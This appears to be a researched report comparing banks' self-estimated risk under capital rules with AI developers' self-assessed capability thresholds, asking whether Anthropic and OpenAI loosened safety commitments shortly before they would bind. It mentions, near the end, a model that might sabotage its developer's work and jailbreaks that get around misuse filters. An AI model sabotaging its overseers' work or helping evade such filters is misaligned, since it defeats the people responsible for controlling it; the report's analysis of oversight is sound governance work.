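# Do AI developers revise their risk assessments when safety commitments are about to bind?

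## How can a risk estimate decide what its author may do?

Some rules limit what an organisation may do according to the risk it runs, but let the organisation measure that risk itself. Banking regulation has worked partly this way since the 2000s. Many large banks estimate how likely their borrowers are to default, and those estimates help to determine how much the banks can lend. Since 2023, companies that develop the most capable AI models have adopted similar rules for themselves. They test their own models for dangerous abilities, and their policies call for added protections, a delayed release or a halt to training if they find one. In both cases, a lower risk estimate gives the organisation more freedom. It may have a good reason to lower the estimate, such as better data or the discovery that a test was faulty, but an outsider who sees only the new figure cannot easily tell whether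 it was lowered for such a reason or to gain that freedom.

### Bank capital

A bank pays for most of its loans with other people's money, chiefly deposits. The rest comes from its owners, who bought its shares and left past profits in the business, and this owners' part makes up the bulk of what regulators count as capital. Capital absorbs losses first. A bank that has lent 100 million and has 5 million of capital can lose 5 million on bad loans before its depositors and other creditors stand to lose anything. (Capital is not a reserve of cash in a vault. It describes where the money came from, and the bank has lent it out along with the rest.)

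Regulators want banks with riskier loans to have more capital, so they do not simply compare capital with total lending. They require the bank to multiply each loan by a weight for its risk and add up the results. The total is the bank's risk-weighted assets, and it forms the bottom half of the capital ratio:

capital ratio = capital ÷ risk-weighted assets

The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, where central banks and supervisors agree on international standards, sets a minimum of 8%, and national regulators add buffers to it. A bank that falls short may have to stop paying dividends, raise money or shrink, and in a bad case its supervisor can close it.

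Under the standard approach, regulators publish the weights in a table, in which an ordinary loan to a company without a credit rating typically has a weight of 100%. Since the Basel Committee's 2004 accord, banks with their supervisor's permission have been able to use their own estimates instead. The main one is the probability of default, the chance that a borrower fails to repay within a year. The bank puts this number into a formula written by regulators, which calculates how much the bank would lose on the loan in a year so bad that only one in a thousand would be worse, and converts that loss into a weight. A lower probability of default gives a lower weight.

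To see how much can depend on this, we can compare two average risk weights for a bank with 100 million of loans, 5 million of capital and a capital requirement of 8%.

| | Average weight 80% | Average weight 60% |
|---|---|---|
| Loans | 100 million | 100 million |
| Capital | 5 million | 5 million |
| Risk-weighted assets | 80 million | 60 million |
| Capital ratio | 6.25% | 8.33% |
| Capital needed at 8% | 6.4 million | 4.8 million |
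| Result | Breach, 1.4 million short | Pass, 0.2 million to spare |

The loans and the capital are the same, and only the risk estimate has changed. The dividing line is an average risk weight of 62.5%, at which the 5 million in capital is exactly 8% of risk-weighted assets.

Suppose all the bank's loans went to companies and have two and a half years to run, and that the bank expects to lose 45% of a loan if the borrower defaults. Under the Basel formula, the risk weight would then fall from about 80% to about 60% if the bank lowered its estimate of the yearly probability of default from 0.7% to 0.37%. Among a thousand borrowers, that is the difference between seven defaults a year and roughly four, which could be the result of one lucky year.

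The bank has other ways to get back above 8%. It could raise 1.4 million from shareholders or cut its loans to about 78 million, but both are expensive compared with revising the estimate. The revision could still be right. If the borrowers are that safe, 60% was always the correct weight and the bank was never short of capital. Economists who study what banks did when capital ran low have to distinguish revisions that correct an estimate from those that only avoid these expenses.

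### Safety frameworks

A safety framework is an AI developer's published policy on what it must do once its models have certain capabilities. Examples include Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), first published in September 2023, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), says that Anthropic originally committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level of capability. GovAI adds that such frameworks have since served as a foundation for regulation in California, New York and the European Union.

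The central idea is the capability threshold, a described level of dangerous ability that calls for stated action once a model reaches it. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), a version the company has since replaced, used the threshold to determine when protections needed an upgrade and the required safeguard to determine what standard they had to meet. A required safeguard can be a filter against misuse, a security standard, a pause or a report.

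Thresholds are described in words, usually in terms of what a person could do with the model's help. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has one for models that give people with only basic relevant training meaningfully more help in creating known biological or chemical threats than the tools available in 2021. Two thresholds in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) matter especially for the history of revisions. The novel-weapons threshold covers models that could help people develop new chemical or biological weapons, and the automated-research threshold covers models that could replace Anthropic's researchers or dramatically speed up AI progress.

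*Updating our Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI's short summary of its policy, describes two capability thresholds. A model reaches the High threshold if it could amplify existing routes to severe harm, and the Critical threshold if it could open new ones. OpenAI requires sufficient safeguards before releasing a model that reaches High. If the model reaches Critical, it also needs them during development, even if OpenAI doesn't plan to release it.

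When a threshold is written in words, the developer has to estimate from evidence whether a particular model has reached it. OpenAI starts with automated tests that measure proxies for the dangerous ability, and it chooses in advance which scores will count as warning signs. It can then do slower work, such as laboratory studies or probing by human experts. Staff compile the results of the automated tests into a report. The company uses the evidence to make a capability finding, which is its decision that the model has, has not, or may have reached the threshold.

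Suppose a developer wants to release a model named Heron (an invented case), and its framework contains a threshold for meaningful help to novices in making biological weapons. The steps might go like this:

1. Evaluation. Heron answers 74 of 100 questions on fixing failed laboratory procedures. The company had chosen 70 as its warning score, so it runs a trial in which biology graduates plan a harmless but comparable procedure, half of them with Heron and half with only the internet. The Heron group does clearly better.
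2. Capability finding. The company's leaders compare this evidence with the wording of the threshold and conclude that Heron has reached it.
3. Required safeguard. The finding is the commitment trigger, the event that brings a safeguard into force. Here the framework demands a filter that skilled testers cannot reliably get around.
4. Decision. Testers get around the filter in two days. The company puts off the launch by six weeks to strengthen it.

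If Heron had answered 62 questions correctly, the company might have stopped after the first step and launched on time. But the score is not the only evidence. OpenAI describes its determinations as a "holistic judgment based on the totality of available evidence", which includes doubts about the tests. Heron's developer might discover that the model had memorised some answers because the questions had leaked into its training data, and that the graduates in the Heron group happened to have more laboratory experience. It could then conclude that Heron had not reached the threshold. It would launch the same model with the same filter on schedule, much as the bank passed its test without changing its loans or capital.

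When the evidence is unclear, a lot depends on the burden of proof. In its 2025 policy, Anthropic committed to treating a model as having passed a threshold whenever it could not show that the model was sufficiently far below it. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, a separate document written to meet legal requirements, reports that the company has treated models as over a threshold when it could not rule that out, even without direct evidence. Under this kind of practice, safeguards apply somewhat before a model has been shown to have the dangerous ability. The developer's confidence in its own tests can also decide whether a model is released.

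### When a constraint binds, and how much room is left

A constraint is binding when, on the unrevised estimate, it would stop or change what the bank or developer wants to do. The 8% rule binds the bank in the example because, at an average weight of 80%, the bank cannot carry on with its present loans and capital. The definition uses the unrevised estimate because once the bank has lowered the average weight to 60%, the rule no longer stops anything, and someone who looked only at the new figures would conclude that it had never constrained the bank.

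Whether a commitment binds also depends on what the organisation wants. A requirement to secure a model before release does not bind a company that has no plans to release it or has already secured it for other reasons.

Headroom is the distance left before a constraint binds, and a bank can express it as a number. At an average weight of 60%, the bank has a third of a percentage point of headroom, or 200,000 of capital.

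A developer's headroom has two parts. One is the distance between the model's abilities and the threshold, which is hard to express as a number because the threshold is defined in words. A test score measures this distance only roughly. OpenAI treats any single round of testing as a lower bound on what a model can do, since users may later find better ways to draw out its abilities. The model may therefore be closer to the threshold than the tests indicate.

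The other part is how ready the safeguards are that a finding would trigger. If Heron's filter had already withstood the testers, a finding that Heron had reached the threshold would have meant little more than some paperwork for the company. Because the filter was unfinished, the same finding meant a six-week delay. So a developer can be under little pressure even when its model is right at a threshold, but if its safeguards are far behind schedule, it has reason to worry about a model that is still some way below one.

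Written policies can impose severe consequences when safeguards are not ready. Anthropic's 2025 policy allowed interim measures that gave the same level of assurance but were quicker to put in place. If none were available, Anthropic would withdraw the model from use, or delete its weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) if the problem was security. It would also pause the training of any model at least as capable until the security standard was in place. Anthropic expected to need the harsher steps only rarely. Under OpenAI's 2025 framework, the company must halt further development at the Critical level until it has specified adequate safeguards. It had not specified them when it published the framework, so the second part of its headroom at that level was zero.

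In its present policy, Anthropic instead lists its own plans next to recommendations for the whole industry, and states that it cannot commit to following the recommendations unilaterally. A risk finding may still require Anthropic to obtain an outside review or disclose information, but to pause only under some conditions. If Anthropic concludes that a model has crossed the automated-research threshold, the model counts as "highly capable", and Anthropic must obtain an outside review of any risk report that covers the model and whose public version omits important information. Anthropic has also promised to delay development and deployment as needed in certain circumstances, for instance if it has a clear lead over competitors and cannot yet make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained.

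### What a developer can revise

Heron's developer could change four things to avoid an unwanted delay. It could also change each of them in the direction of caution. A loosening is a revision that makes a constraint less likely to bind, and a tightening is one that makes it more likely to bind.

The developer could change the required safeguard. The framework might require a filter that stops amateurs, where it used to require one that stops skilled testers, or the developer might replace the delay with a promise to publish a report. Heron would still be over the threshold, but the developer would have to do less about it.

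The developer could change the threshold's wording, for example from "meaningful help to novices" to "help that lets novices complete every step without an expert". The trial with the graduates showed a clear benefit, but not one that strong, so Heron would fall below the new threshold on the same evidence. The developer might have a respectable argument for the change, perhaps that the old wording covered models that posed no real danger.

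The company can change its capability finding without editing the framework. It could raise the warning score from 70 to 80, substitute a harder test, or give the trial less weight because it was small. These choices leave a lot of room for judgment, and Anthropic acknowledges in its 2026 policy that it cannot yet say in advance, in highly specific detail, which evaluations will determine whether a model has passed a threshold. Readers can compare a framework's old and new wording, but a change in how leaders interpret a test may leave no public trace.

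Finally, the risk rating is the developer's statement of how much risk remains after safeguards, in words such as "very low" or "low". Heron's developer might accept that the model is over the threshold and that the filter has holes, and still judge the remaining risk low enough for release. OpenAI makes this judgment when it decides whether safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, taking into account the risk that other companies' models already pose. Anthropic plans to publish risk reports every three to six months, stating how much risk it thinks remains and whether the benefits justify it. Its *Risk Report* (2026), dated August, is one of these.

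A bank that uses its own estimates has a much narrower range than this. It cannot change the 8% or the formula that turns a probability of default into a weight. The part it controls is most similar to the capability finding and the tests behind it.

### Who approves a revision

The developers' frameworks give different people authority over different revisions. Banking divides the same work between the bank and the state.

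| What changes | Anthropic, July 2026 policy | OpenAI, April 2025 framework | Nearest equivalent at a bank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Required safeguard in the framework | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer propose; board approves after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust | Safety Advisory Group recommends; chief executive or a delegate decides | Minimum capital ratio: regulators set it |
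| Threshold's wording | Same as above | Same as above | Formula for risk weights: regulators set it |
| Capability finding | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Safety Advisory Group assesses; chief executive or a delegate makes the final decision | Probability of default: the bank estimates it with a model that its supervisor has approved |
| Risk rating | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer; in one case the board and the trust as well | Same as for the finding | Risk-weighted assets: the bank calculates them with the regulators' formula |

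Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy, need the board's approval to change the policy's text. They can approve a risk report, including its findings and ratings, without the board, but they must promptly share their decision with the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that chooses some of the company's directors. However, the board and the trust must both approve the report if a decision to go ahead relies to a major extent on the argument that Anthropic's models add little to the danger that other companies' models already pose. A rating can therefore affect who gets to decide. If the two executives judge the risk low in its own right, they don't need the comparison with competitors and can approve the report themselves.

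Anthropic also lists some of its planned safeguards outside the policy, as public goals in a Frontier Safety Roadmap. The policy does not name anyone who must approve changes to the roadmap. Anthropic has said that it will try not to weaken a goal merely because the company cannot meet it, and that it will discuss any changes in its risk reports.

OpenAI's leadership appoints the members of its Safety Advisory Group from within the company, for one-year terms, and also appoints the chair. Leadership can make decisions without the group's participation, but a board committee can review those decisions and the board may reverse them. Changes to the framework go through the same process, with the group making a recommendation. These arrangements may not last. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported on 18 August that the company was rewriting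 the framework, though OpenAI's *Path to Astra* shows that the company was still using it to classify a new model on 1 September.

Neither company needs an outsider's consent to revise its framework. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal post by an Anthropic employee, says the company has always been able to revise its policy, even if readers got the impression that it couldn't. Anthropic does promise to publish each new version by the day it takes effect, with a record of the differences, and Anthropic (2026) keeps a dated list of versions with a short reason for each. OpenAI promises to publish material changes to its legal-compliance document within 30 days, with its justification for them, but makes no such promise for the Preparedness Framework. It presents the changes to the legal-compliance document to two boards "for oversight".

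Outside reviewers also comment on risk reports but do not approve them. Reviewers appointed by Anthropic may publish their disagreements with a report, and the trust may request such a review at any time. The policy requires a review only if Anthropic itself concludes that a model has crossed the automated-research threshold.

A bank needs permission from its supervisor, a public authority, before it can use its own risk estimates. The conditions include having at least five years of data on past defaults and having the model checked by people independent of those who built it. In the European Union, the bank must get permission again before it makes a material change to the model, and must notify the supervisor of smaller changes. The supervisor can withdraw permission or demand extra capital. Under the latest Basel standard, a bank also may not put a company's probability of default below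 0.05%. A second limit, once fully in force, will prevent the bank's total risk-weighted assets from falling below 72.5% of what the standard approach would give. AI developers have no equivalent of the standard approach to compare with their own estimates.

The supervisor approves the model, but the bank applies it to thousands of borrowers. Bank staff decide which grade a company belongs in, how to treat missing data, and when a run of good years justifies a lower risk estimate. They make these choices knowing how much capital the bank has left.

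## What did banks do to their risk estimates when capital was short?

Banks with little capital have tended to report lower risk than their better-capitalised peers, or than their later losses justified. Economists have found this in business loans in the United States and Germany and on the trading desks of large international banks. It is harder to tell when the estimates became too low. A bank may cut an existing estimate because it needs capital, but it may also have built an optimistic model years earlier, or kept using an old one while conditions got worse. Most studies measure how low the estimates were, and only a few track individual revisions.

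### Several banks, one borrower

A large company often borrows from a group of banks, called a syndicate, under a single contract. Each bank owns a share of the loan and makes its own estimate of the company's probability of default. The true probability is the same for every bank.

Plosser and Santos (2014), in *Banks’ Incentives and the Quality of Internal Risk Models*, used this to compare 15 very large banks. American supervisors collect the banks' risk estimates for big syndicated loans every quarter, and the data covered nearly 15,000 loans between 2010 and 2013. For each loan, they took the median of the banks' estimates and measured how far each bank's estimate was above or below it. They compared these deviations with each bank's Tier 1 ratio, a capital ratio that counts only the highest-quality capital, mainly shareholders' money.

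Banks with lower capital ratios reported lower risk. On average, a bank whose Tier 1 ratio was one percentage point lower put the same borrower's probability of default 0.07 percentage points lower. The median estimate was about 0.7%. Across whole loan portfolios, the gap in default probability between banks with little capital and banks with plenty was as large as one percentage point. Plosser and Santos calculated that a gap this large could improve the capital ratio of a typical loan portfolio by as much as 33%, which would turn 9% into 12% without any new capital.

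Plosser and Santos found that banks with lower risk estimates tended to have lower capital ratios. Lower estimates raise a bank's capital ratio. On its own, that effect would have given the banks with the lowest estimates the highest ratios.

Banks with less capital might report lower risk estimates simply because cautious banks both keep more capital and judge borrowers more harshly. To account for this, Plosser and Santos compared each bank with itself over time, which removes lasting differences in caution. A bank's estimates were still lower, relative to its peers', when its own capital was lower. The association was stronger for large loans, where understating the risk would save more capital, and for risky borrowers, where saving any capital would take a bigger cut to the estimate. It was also stronger for private companies, which outsiders know less about.

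The study also compared banks' risk estimates with the interest rates they charged. A bank that arranges a loan has good reason to use everything it knows about the borrower when it sets the rate. If the risk estimate it reports to its supervisor reflects the same knowledge, the two should move together. At banks with less capital, the reported estimates explained less of the variation in interest rates, and the banks charged more for each unit of reported risk. These banks seem to have charged for some risk that they left out of their estimates. But only eight banks had arranged enough loans for this test, and some of the results were only weakly significant.

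The study has other weaknesses. Plosser and Santos did not check the estimates against actual defaults, so they could show that low-capital banks were more optimistic than their peers but not that the low estimates were wrong. Their benchmark was the median estimate for each loan, but the typical loan had estimates from only two banks. The median is then the midpoint between the two, so one pessimistic bank makes the other look optimistic. Some of the 15 banks were also still in a trial period, when their estimates did not yet affect their official capital requirements. These banks had reason to want a lenient model for later, but it did not yet reduce the capital they had to hold. The journal version, *Banks' Incentives and Inconsistent Risk Models* (Plosser and Santos, 2018), also concludes that banks underreport risk in response to capital constraints.

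### Trading losses and the bank's own limit

It can take years to find out whether an estimate of default risk was too low. Estimates of trading risk are much faster to check, because trading desks make or lose money every day. A bank that trades in shares, bonds or currencies calculates its "value at risk", a loss that it expects to exceed on only one trading day in a hundred. If it reports a value at risk of 50 million and then loses 60 million in a day, that day counts as an exception.

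A quarter has about 63 trading days, so a bank with an accurate model should average 0.63 exceptions per quarter. This is true however much risk the bank takes, because a bank that takes more risk should also report a larger value at risk. Too many exceptions therefore suggest that the bank's estimate was too low.

*The Strategic Under-Reporting of Bank Risk* (Begley, Purnanandam and Zheng, 2017) takes these figures from the financial reports of 16 commercial banks in the United States, Canada and Europe between 2002 and 2013. When a bank's equity was one standard deviation lower at the start of a quarter, it had 1.17 more exceptions during that quarter, compared with an average of 0.54. The calculation controls for lasting differences between banks and for shocks that hit all of them in the same quarter. The paper measures capital as equity divided by total assets, without risk weights,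 so that a bank could not raise the measure by understating its risk. It roughly estimates that a bank with equity one standard deviation below that of a truthful bank was understating its value at risk by about 20%.

One standard deviation in equity is a big change, and few banks would move that far in a year. The standard deviation reflects differences between banks as well as changes within each bank over time, and the middle half of the sample ranged from about 4% equity to about 9%.

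The financial crisis is the more serious worry. The banks averaged 0.09 exceptions per quarter before 2007, 1.52 from 2007 to 2009, and 0.15 afterwards. Some banks may have been worse prepared than others, so that they lost equity and their models failed at the same time. To distinguish this explanation from a wish to save capital, Begley and colleagues examined the penalties for having too many exceptions.

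Under the Basel rules of the time, a bank's capital requirement for trading risk was its own estimate of ten-day value at risk times a multiplier. The multiplier depended on the number of exceptions in the past year.

| Exceptions in the past year | Zone | Multiplier |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 4 | Green | 3 |
| 5 to 9 | Yellow | Between 3 and 4, rising with the number of exceptions |
| 10 or more | Red | 4 |

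After a fifth exception, the bank also had to prove to its supervisor that its model was sound, and might have to hand over much more detailed data. A bank in the green zone therefore had good reason to report cautiously and stay there. Once it was in the yellow zone, it faced most of these consequences anyway, so another exception would do less additional harm, while reporting a lower value at risk would still immediately reduce the capital it needed. This means the incentive to underreport rises sharply at the border between the zones. Model quality presumably doesn't change sharply there, because whether a bank has had four exceptions or five is partly luck.

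Begley and colleagues sorted the banks by their exceptions over the previous three quarters, assuming that the next quarter would normally add about one. Banks with four to eight, which could expect to be in the yellow zone whatever they did, averaged 2.38 exceptions in the next quarter, while banks with three or fewer averaged 0.28. Because a bank with eight past exceptions probably does have a worse model than a bank with none, the economists also compared only banks with two to seven. Those with four or more averaged 2.48, and those with two or three averaged 0.50. The increase in exceptions among banks with four or more was also larger when equity was low.

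The jump makes a causal reading more plausible but doesn't prove it. The test relies on just 24 yellow observations out of 445. Even in the narrower comparison, the yellow banks had more past exceptions by definition, and a model that failed in the spring may well fail again in the summer even if the bank isn't deliberately understating its risk. The link between equity and exceptions also came mostly from quarters when the whole financial system was under stress. Begley and colleagues see this as a sign of stronger incentives, since new capital is most expensive at such times, but models built in good faith are also most likely to fail then.

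### Reported defaults and actual defaults

In *The Limits of Model-Based Regulation*, Behn, Haselmann and Vig (2021) studied German loans from 2008 to 2012, after Germany had begun to let banks use their own risk estimates. Unlike Plosser and Santos, they had a record of which borrowers later defaulted. Banks had to switch one portfolio at a time, as supervisors approved the model for each, so for several years the same bank had some loans whose estimates determined its capital requirement and others whose estimates did not.

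At the 45 banks that made the switch, estimates that counted towards capital were below the actual default rate in every year of the study. Estimates that did not yet count were about right in 2008 and slightly too high after that. On average, the banks reported a default probability of 1.8% for loans whose estimates counted and 2.6% for the others, although borrowers in the first group defaulted more often. If the banks had used actual default rates, they would have needed 34.7 billion euros more capital for the first group, an increase of 76%.

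Because the two groups might have contained different sorts of borrowers, Behn and colleagues looked at companies that borrowed from two of these banks in the same year, where the estimate counted at only one bank. For the same company, the estimate that counted was 22% to 29% lower than the one that didn't.

The underestimates are hard to explain as bad luck in a recession, because the banks kept underestimating defaults through the recovery, and did so only on loans whose estimates affected capital. They also charged more interest on those loans, 8.8% on average against 7.9% on the others, so they seem to have known that these borrowers were risky. The models for those loans were better than the others at distinguishing borrowers who would default from those who wouldn't, but a model can rank borrowers well and still give all of them a probability of default that is too low.

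The evidence so far is about what happens when an estimate affects capital at all, not specifically when capital is short. To test whether a shortage matters, Behn and colleagues compared banks with one another, using only loans whose risk estimates affected capital requirements. Banks with less capital reported lower probabilities of default for the same company in the same year. This comparison is less controlled than the rest of the study because it holds the borrower fixed but not the bank, so some other difference between banks with more and less capital could explain the result.

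### Choosing a softer method

Supervisors would notice if a bank simply replaced its risk estimate with a lower number. In *Strategic Risk-Modelling by Banks*, Mariathasan, Merrouche and Sizova therefore looked for the source of low estimates in the methods that 17 large banks used to calculate value at risk between 2002 and 2019.

Banks can estimate risk by replaying past price movements, which is called historical simulation, or by generating a wide range of random scenarios, which is called Monte Carlo simulation. Banks that used Monte Carlo reported about 10% more risk. The rules required at least one year of historical data, and banks that used more reported about 50% more risk. Banks with low equity were on average 30% less likely to make the conservative choices. Outside turbulent periods, the less conservative methods did not lead to frequent exceptions, so a supervisor who relied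 on counting exceptions would usually have seen nothing wrong.

Their third choice fits the pattern less well. Banks need a figure for losses over ten days, which they can either calculate directly or get by multiplying the one-day figure by the square root of ten. Mariathasan and colleagues found that low-equity banks were less likely to calculate the ten-day figure directly, even though multiplying gave a result about 13% higher.

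The journal version, *Strategic Risk Modelling by Banks* (Merrouche, Mariathasan and Sizova, 2026), adds that banks with a softer simulation method had higher actual market risk but reported lower risk to the regulator. This is the most recent evidence in this line of work, but the banks are essentially the ones that Begley and colleagues studied, over a longer period. The industry has also been moving from Monte Carlo to historical simulation, which is simpler to run, so a bank that switches may just be following other banks.

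A bank can also offset risk in one department with lower estimates in another. Abbassi and Schmidt (2018), in *A comprehensive view on risk reporting*, studied 38 German banks and found that those with more risk on their trading desks reported lower probabilities of default for their ordinary borrowers. A bank with trading risk one standard deviation higher reported probabilities only about 0.03 percentage points lower, but this reduced the risk weight by some 3.6 percentage points. The effect was stronger among the quarter of banks with the lowest capital ratios. Someone who examined only the loan models would have missed the reason, because the pressure came from the trading desks.

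Abbassi and Schmidt think the banks stayed within the discretion that regulators had given them, and their results don't indicate that the banks tampered with models after approval. Behn and colleagues likewise say that their paper is not about outright fraud. None of these studies includes direct evidence of what anyone at a bank intended.

### Most disagreement is not about capital

Banks' risk estimates for the same borrower differ a great deal, and most of the disagreement has no consistent direction. *An analysis of the consistency of banks' internal ratings* (Berg and Koziol, 2017) compared the estimates of 40 German banks for 17,000 companies. Only 5% of the disagreement came from some banks giving generally higher or lower estimates than others. The rest varied by company, with a bank above its peers on some and below them on others. Lasting differences in capital between banks could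 therefore explain at most 5% of the disagreement.

The small part matters more than its share suggests when judging whether banks shade their estimates to save capital. If a bank's estimates are slightly too low for every borrower, the errors add up over thousands of loans, whereas a mix of high and low errors largely cancels out. Berg and Koziol calculated that if the ten largest banks replaced their own risk weights with the average of all the banks', their capital ratios would change by at most a tenth, or about one percentage point, in either direction. This is well below the 33% that Plosser and Santos gave as their upper figure for a loan portfolio, but the first figure is a ratio for the whole bank and the second covers only its syndicated loans.

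Berg and Koziol also examined which bank characteristics go with consistently high or low estimates, and Behn and colleagues list the study among those that confirm their findings. But the study's main figures measure how much banks' estimates differ and do not establish that a shortage of capital caused the difference.

US evidence is mixed on how many banks estimate risk consistently above or below their peers. Federal Reserve economists who compared estimates for syndicated loans found wide dispersion in default probabilities, but few banks that were systematically above or below the median. Plosser and Santos followed banks for three years and found more consistent differences. One bank's default estimates were on average 25% below the median for the same loans, and another's were 69% above it. But several banks stayed close to the median, and a single low estimate would usually have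 reflected ordinary disagreement between banks.

### Low estimates and lowered estimates

A bank's risk estimates can be too low even if the bank never lowered them, which matters to anyone trying to learn from the date of a revision. In the German study, Behn and colleagues checked whether banks' estimates for existing loans changed when those estimates began to count towards capital. If banks had marked down the risk on these loans, the estimates should have dropped at that point. The study found no significant change.

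The bias appeared in estimates for new loans, so a check for sudden cuts to old estimates would have missed it. Among loans whose risk estimates counted toward capital requirements, the estimates were further below actual default rates for loans made in the year after the reform than for loans made in the year before. The difference was about 0.8 percentage points in 2009 and one percentage point in 2010. Behn and colleagues compare this to Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure becomes less reliable once people are rewarded for it.

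Begley and colleagues come closer to answering the question of timing, because they measured a bank's equity in one quarter and its exceptions in the next. But they did not observe any revisions either. They also found that when a bank had low equity, its reported value at risk rose less with recent market volatility. So a bank may understate its risk by not updating an assumption as markets become more dangerous, in which case there is no revision whose timing could be studied.

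Mariathasan and Merrouche (2014) found that banks' average risk weights fell after regulators approved their internal models, and fell more at weakly capitalised banks. *Modeling Your Stress Away* (Niepmann and Stebunovs, 2018) summarises this finding. Average risk weights can also fall because a bank has changed the loans it makes, so the drop may not come entirely from revised estimates.

Niepmann and Stebunovs studied how European banks changed their models between the 2014 and 2016 stress tests. In these tests, supervisors describe an imaginary recession and the banks use their own models to calculate how much they would lose. The models are secret, but the European Banking Authority publishes the projected losses by bank, country, type of loan and year. Niepmann and Stebunovs used these figures to estimate how each bank's model turned unemployment, inflation and economic growth into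 losses in each test. They could then ask what a bank would have reported in 2016 if it had kept its 2014 model.

The banks that the change of scenario would have hurt most had revised their models in the ways that helped them most. With the 2014 models, projected losses in the 2016 test would have been higher by an average of 1.7% of a bank's core capital, and by 15% for the ten banks that gained most from their revisions. Each version appeared to suit the upcoming test, since the 2014 models also gave lower losses than the 2016 models when applied to the 2014 scenario and loans.

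Investors do not seem to have taken the lower projected losses as a sign that the loans were safer. When the results came out, share prices rose more at banks whose revisions had cut their projected losses more, but so did the price of insuring those banks' debts against default. Safer loans should have made that insurance cheaper. Niepmann and Stebunovs conclude that shareholders were expecting lower capital requirements, and with them higher dividends.

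This is the closest the banking literature comes to directly observing a convenient revision, but the models are reconstructions. The estimate of a bank's losses under its old model and the new scenario helps measure both how much the scenario would have hurt the bank and how much the revision helped it. If that estimate is too high, the bank will seem to have faced a harsher scenario and made a more generous revision, even if it did nothing unusual. Supervisors also challenged the banks' projections before publication, so the banks may not have made every change on their own initiative.

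The revised models' overall accuracy stayed about the same or improved slightly, and it improved more at banks with smaller capital buffers. This finding is the hardest to explain by scarce capital alone. Niepmann and Stebunovs suggest that supervisors may have examined the weaker banks more closely. So a revision can be convenient for a bank without making its model less accurate. The pressure in this case also came from the approaching test rather than specifically from a shortage of capital.

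There is therefore good evidence that banks tend to report lower risk when they are short of capital. Economists find this pattern when they compare different banks' estimates for the same borrower, when they follow the same bank over time, and when they check its estimates against later losses. These methods have different weaknesses, so one flaw is unlikely to explain all the results. There is much less evidence that banks cut existing estimates just as capital runs short. The best test of whether they cut them once the estimates began to affect capital requirements found that they did not.

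### What made detection possible

The economists could get this far because banking gave them four tools.

When several banks rate the same borrower, differences between borrowers cannot explain why the ratings differ. Comparing the ratings doesn't reveal a mistake that all the banks make, and it works less well for quantities that vary from bank to bank. How much a lender recovers after a default, for instance, depends partly on its skill at collecting, so Plosser and Santos concentrated on the probability of default.

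Large banks report their capital every quarter, so researchers can rank them by how much they need relief. An AI developer's headroom is much harder to express as a number. The usual capital ratio depends on the bank's own risk estimates, so a bank that understates its risk looks less constrained than it is. Begley and colleagues avoided this problem by using equity without risk weights.

The rules also abruptly changed the reward for a low risk estimate at a bank's fifth exception and on the day a supervisor approved a portfolio, while the bank and its staff stayed much the same. Regulators had created these changes for other reasons, but economists later used them to study how incentives affected the estimates.

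Finally, Behn and colleagues could compare the banks' estimates with a large number of actual outcomes. If a bank puts a default probability of 1% on each of 100 unconnected borrowers, it will see three or more defaults about one year in twelve even when the estimate is right, so three defaults are weak evidence that the estimate was too low. In 2008 alone, the German data contained more than 51,000 lending relationships whose estimates counted towards capital. With that many, underestimating the default rate by one percentage point means about 500 more defaults than predicted. Without data on defaults, the study could have shown that banks gave lower estimates when capital depended on them, but not which estimates were wrong.

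## Were required safeguards and pauses loosened shortly before they would have applied?

Anthropic has twice loosened an important safety rule before it would have applied. AI developers can rewrite their own rules, unlike banks, which can lower their risk estimates but cannot change their capital requirements. In May 2025, Anthropic narrowed a security standard eight days before it released the first model that had to meet it. In February 2026, it dropped its commitment to pause, when its leaders thought they might build models within two years that would require one. Most of the evidence is about Anthropic, partly because it publishes dated versions of its policy with reasons for each change, which makes its revisions easier to find than its competitors'.

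### Which thieves the security standard had to stop

Anthropic used to group its required safeguards into AI Safety Levels, or ASLs. Until May 2025 it released all its models under ASL-2, whose security measures are meant to stop opportunistic thieves. ASL-3 has a deployment standard, meant to keep users from getting help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and a security standard, meant to stop people from stealing a model's weights. A thief who has the weights can run the model without Anthropic's filters.

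In its first policy, from September 2023, Anthropic called the main ASL-3 requirements "difficult, binding constraints" that might become relevant within a year or two. They became relevant after 20 months, and by then the company had shortened the list of attackers its security had to stop.

| Policy version | Attackers that ASL-3 security had to stop | Attackers it did not have to stop |
|---|---|---|
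| September 2023 | Non-state attackers, and states that did not go to significant expense | States that did go to significant expense |
| March 2025 | Criminals, terrorists, corporate spies, most insiders, and states using broad, untargeted attacks | States that specifically target Anthropic, about ten other groups with state-level resources, and highly sophisticated insiders compromised by a state |
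| May 2025 | As in March, except that the only insiders are those without access to systems that process model weights | As in March, plus all insiders who have or can request such access, and all insiders compromised by a state |

The last change was to a footnote. In March 2025, Anthropic still promised "robust insider risk controls to mitigate most insider risk". In the version of 14 May, it promised to control only "basic insider risk", meaning the risk from people who have no access to systems that process model weights. For example, Anthropic's controls previously had to stop most engineers who could request temporary access to a server running Claude from copying the weights, but after the change they did not have to stop any of these engineers.

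Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under ASL-3 on 22 May. Anthropic's *Activating ASL3 Protections* describes this as a precaution, because the company had not established that the model had reached the weapons threshold. But its policy required ASL-3 unless Anthropic could rule out that the model had reached the threshold, and it could not.

Anthropic explained the change in the policy's changelog. It was worried about large numbers of people getting access to a model without safeguards, and thought a jailbreak (a way of phrasing requests that gets around the filters) was more likely to cause this than theft. It thought employees who might be able to steal the weights added little to this risk because there were relatively few of them. ASL-3 security also applied to models that could replace a junior researcher at Anthropic. For these, its main worry was that the model itself might sabotage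 the company's work, which could happen without theft.

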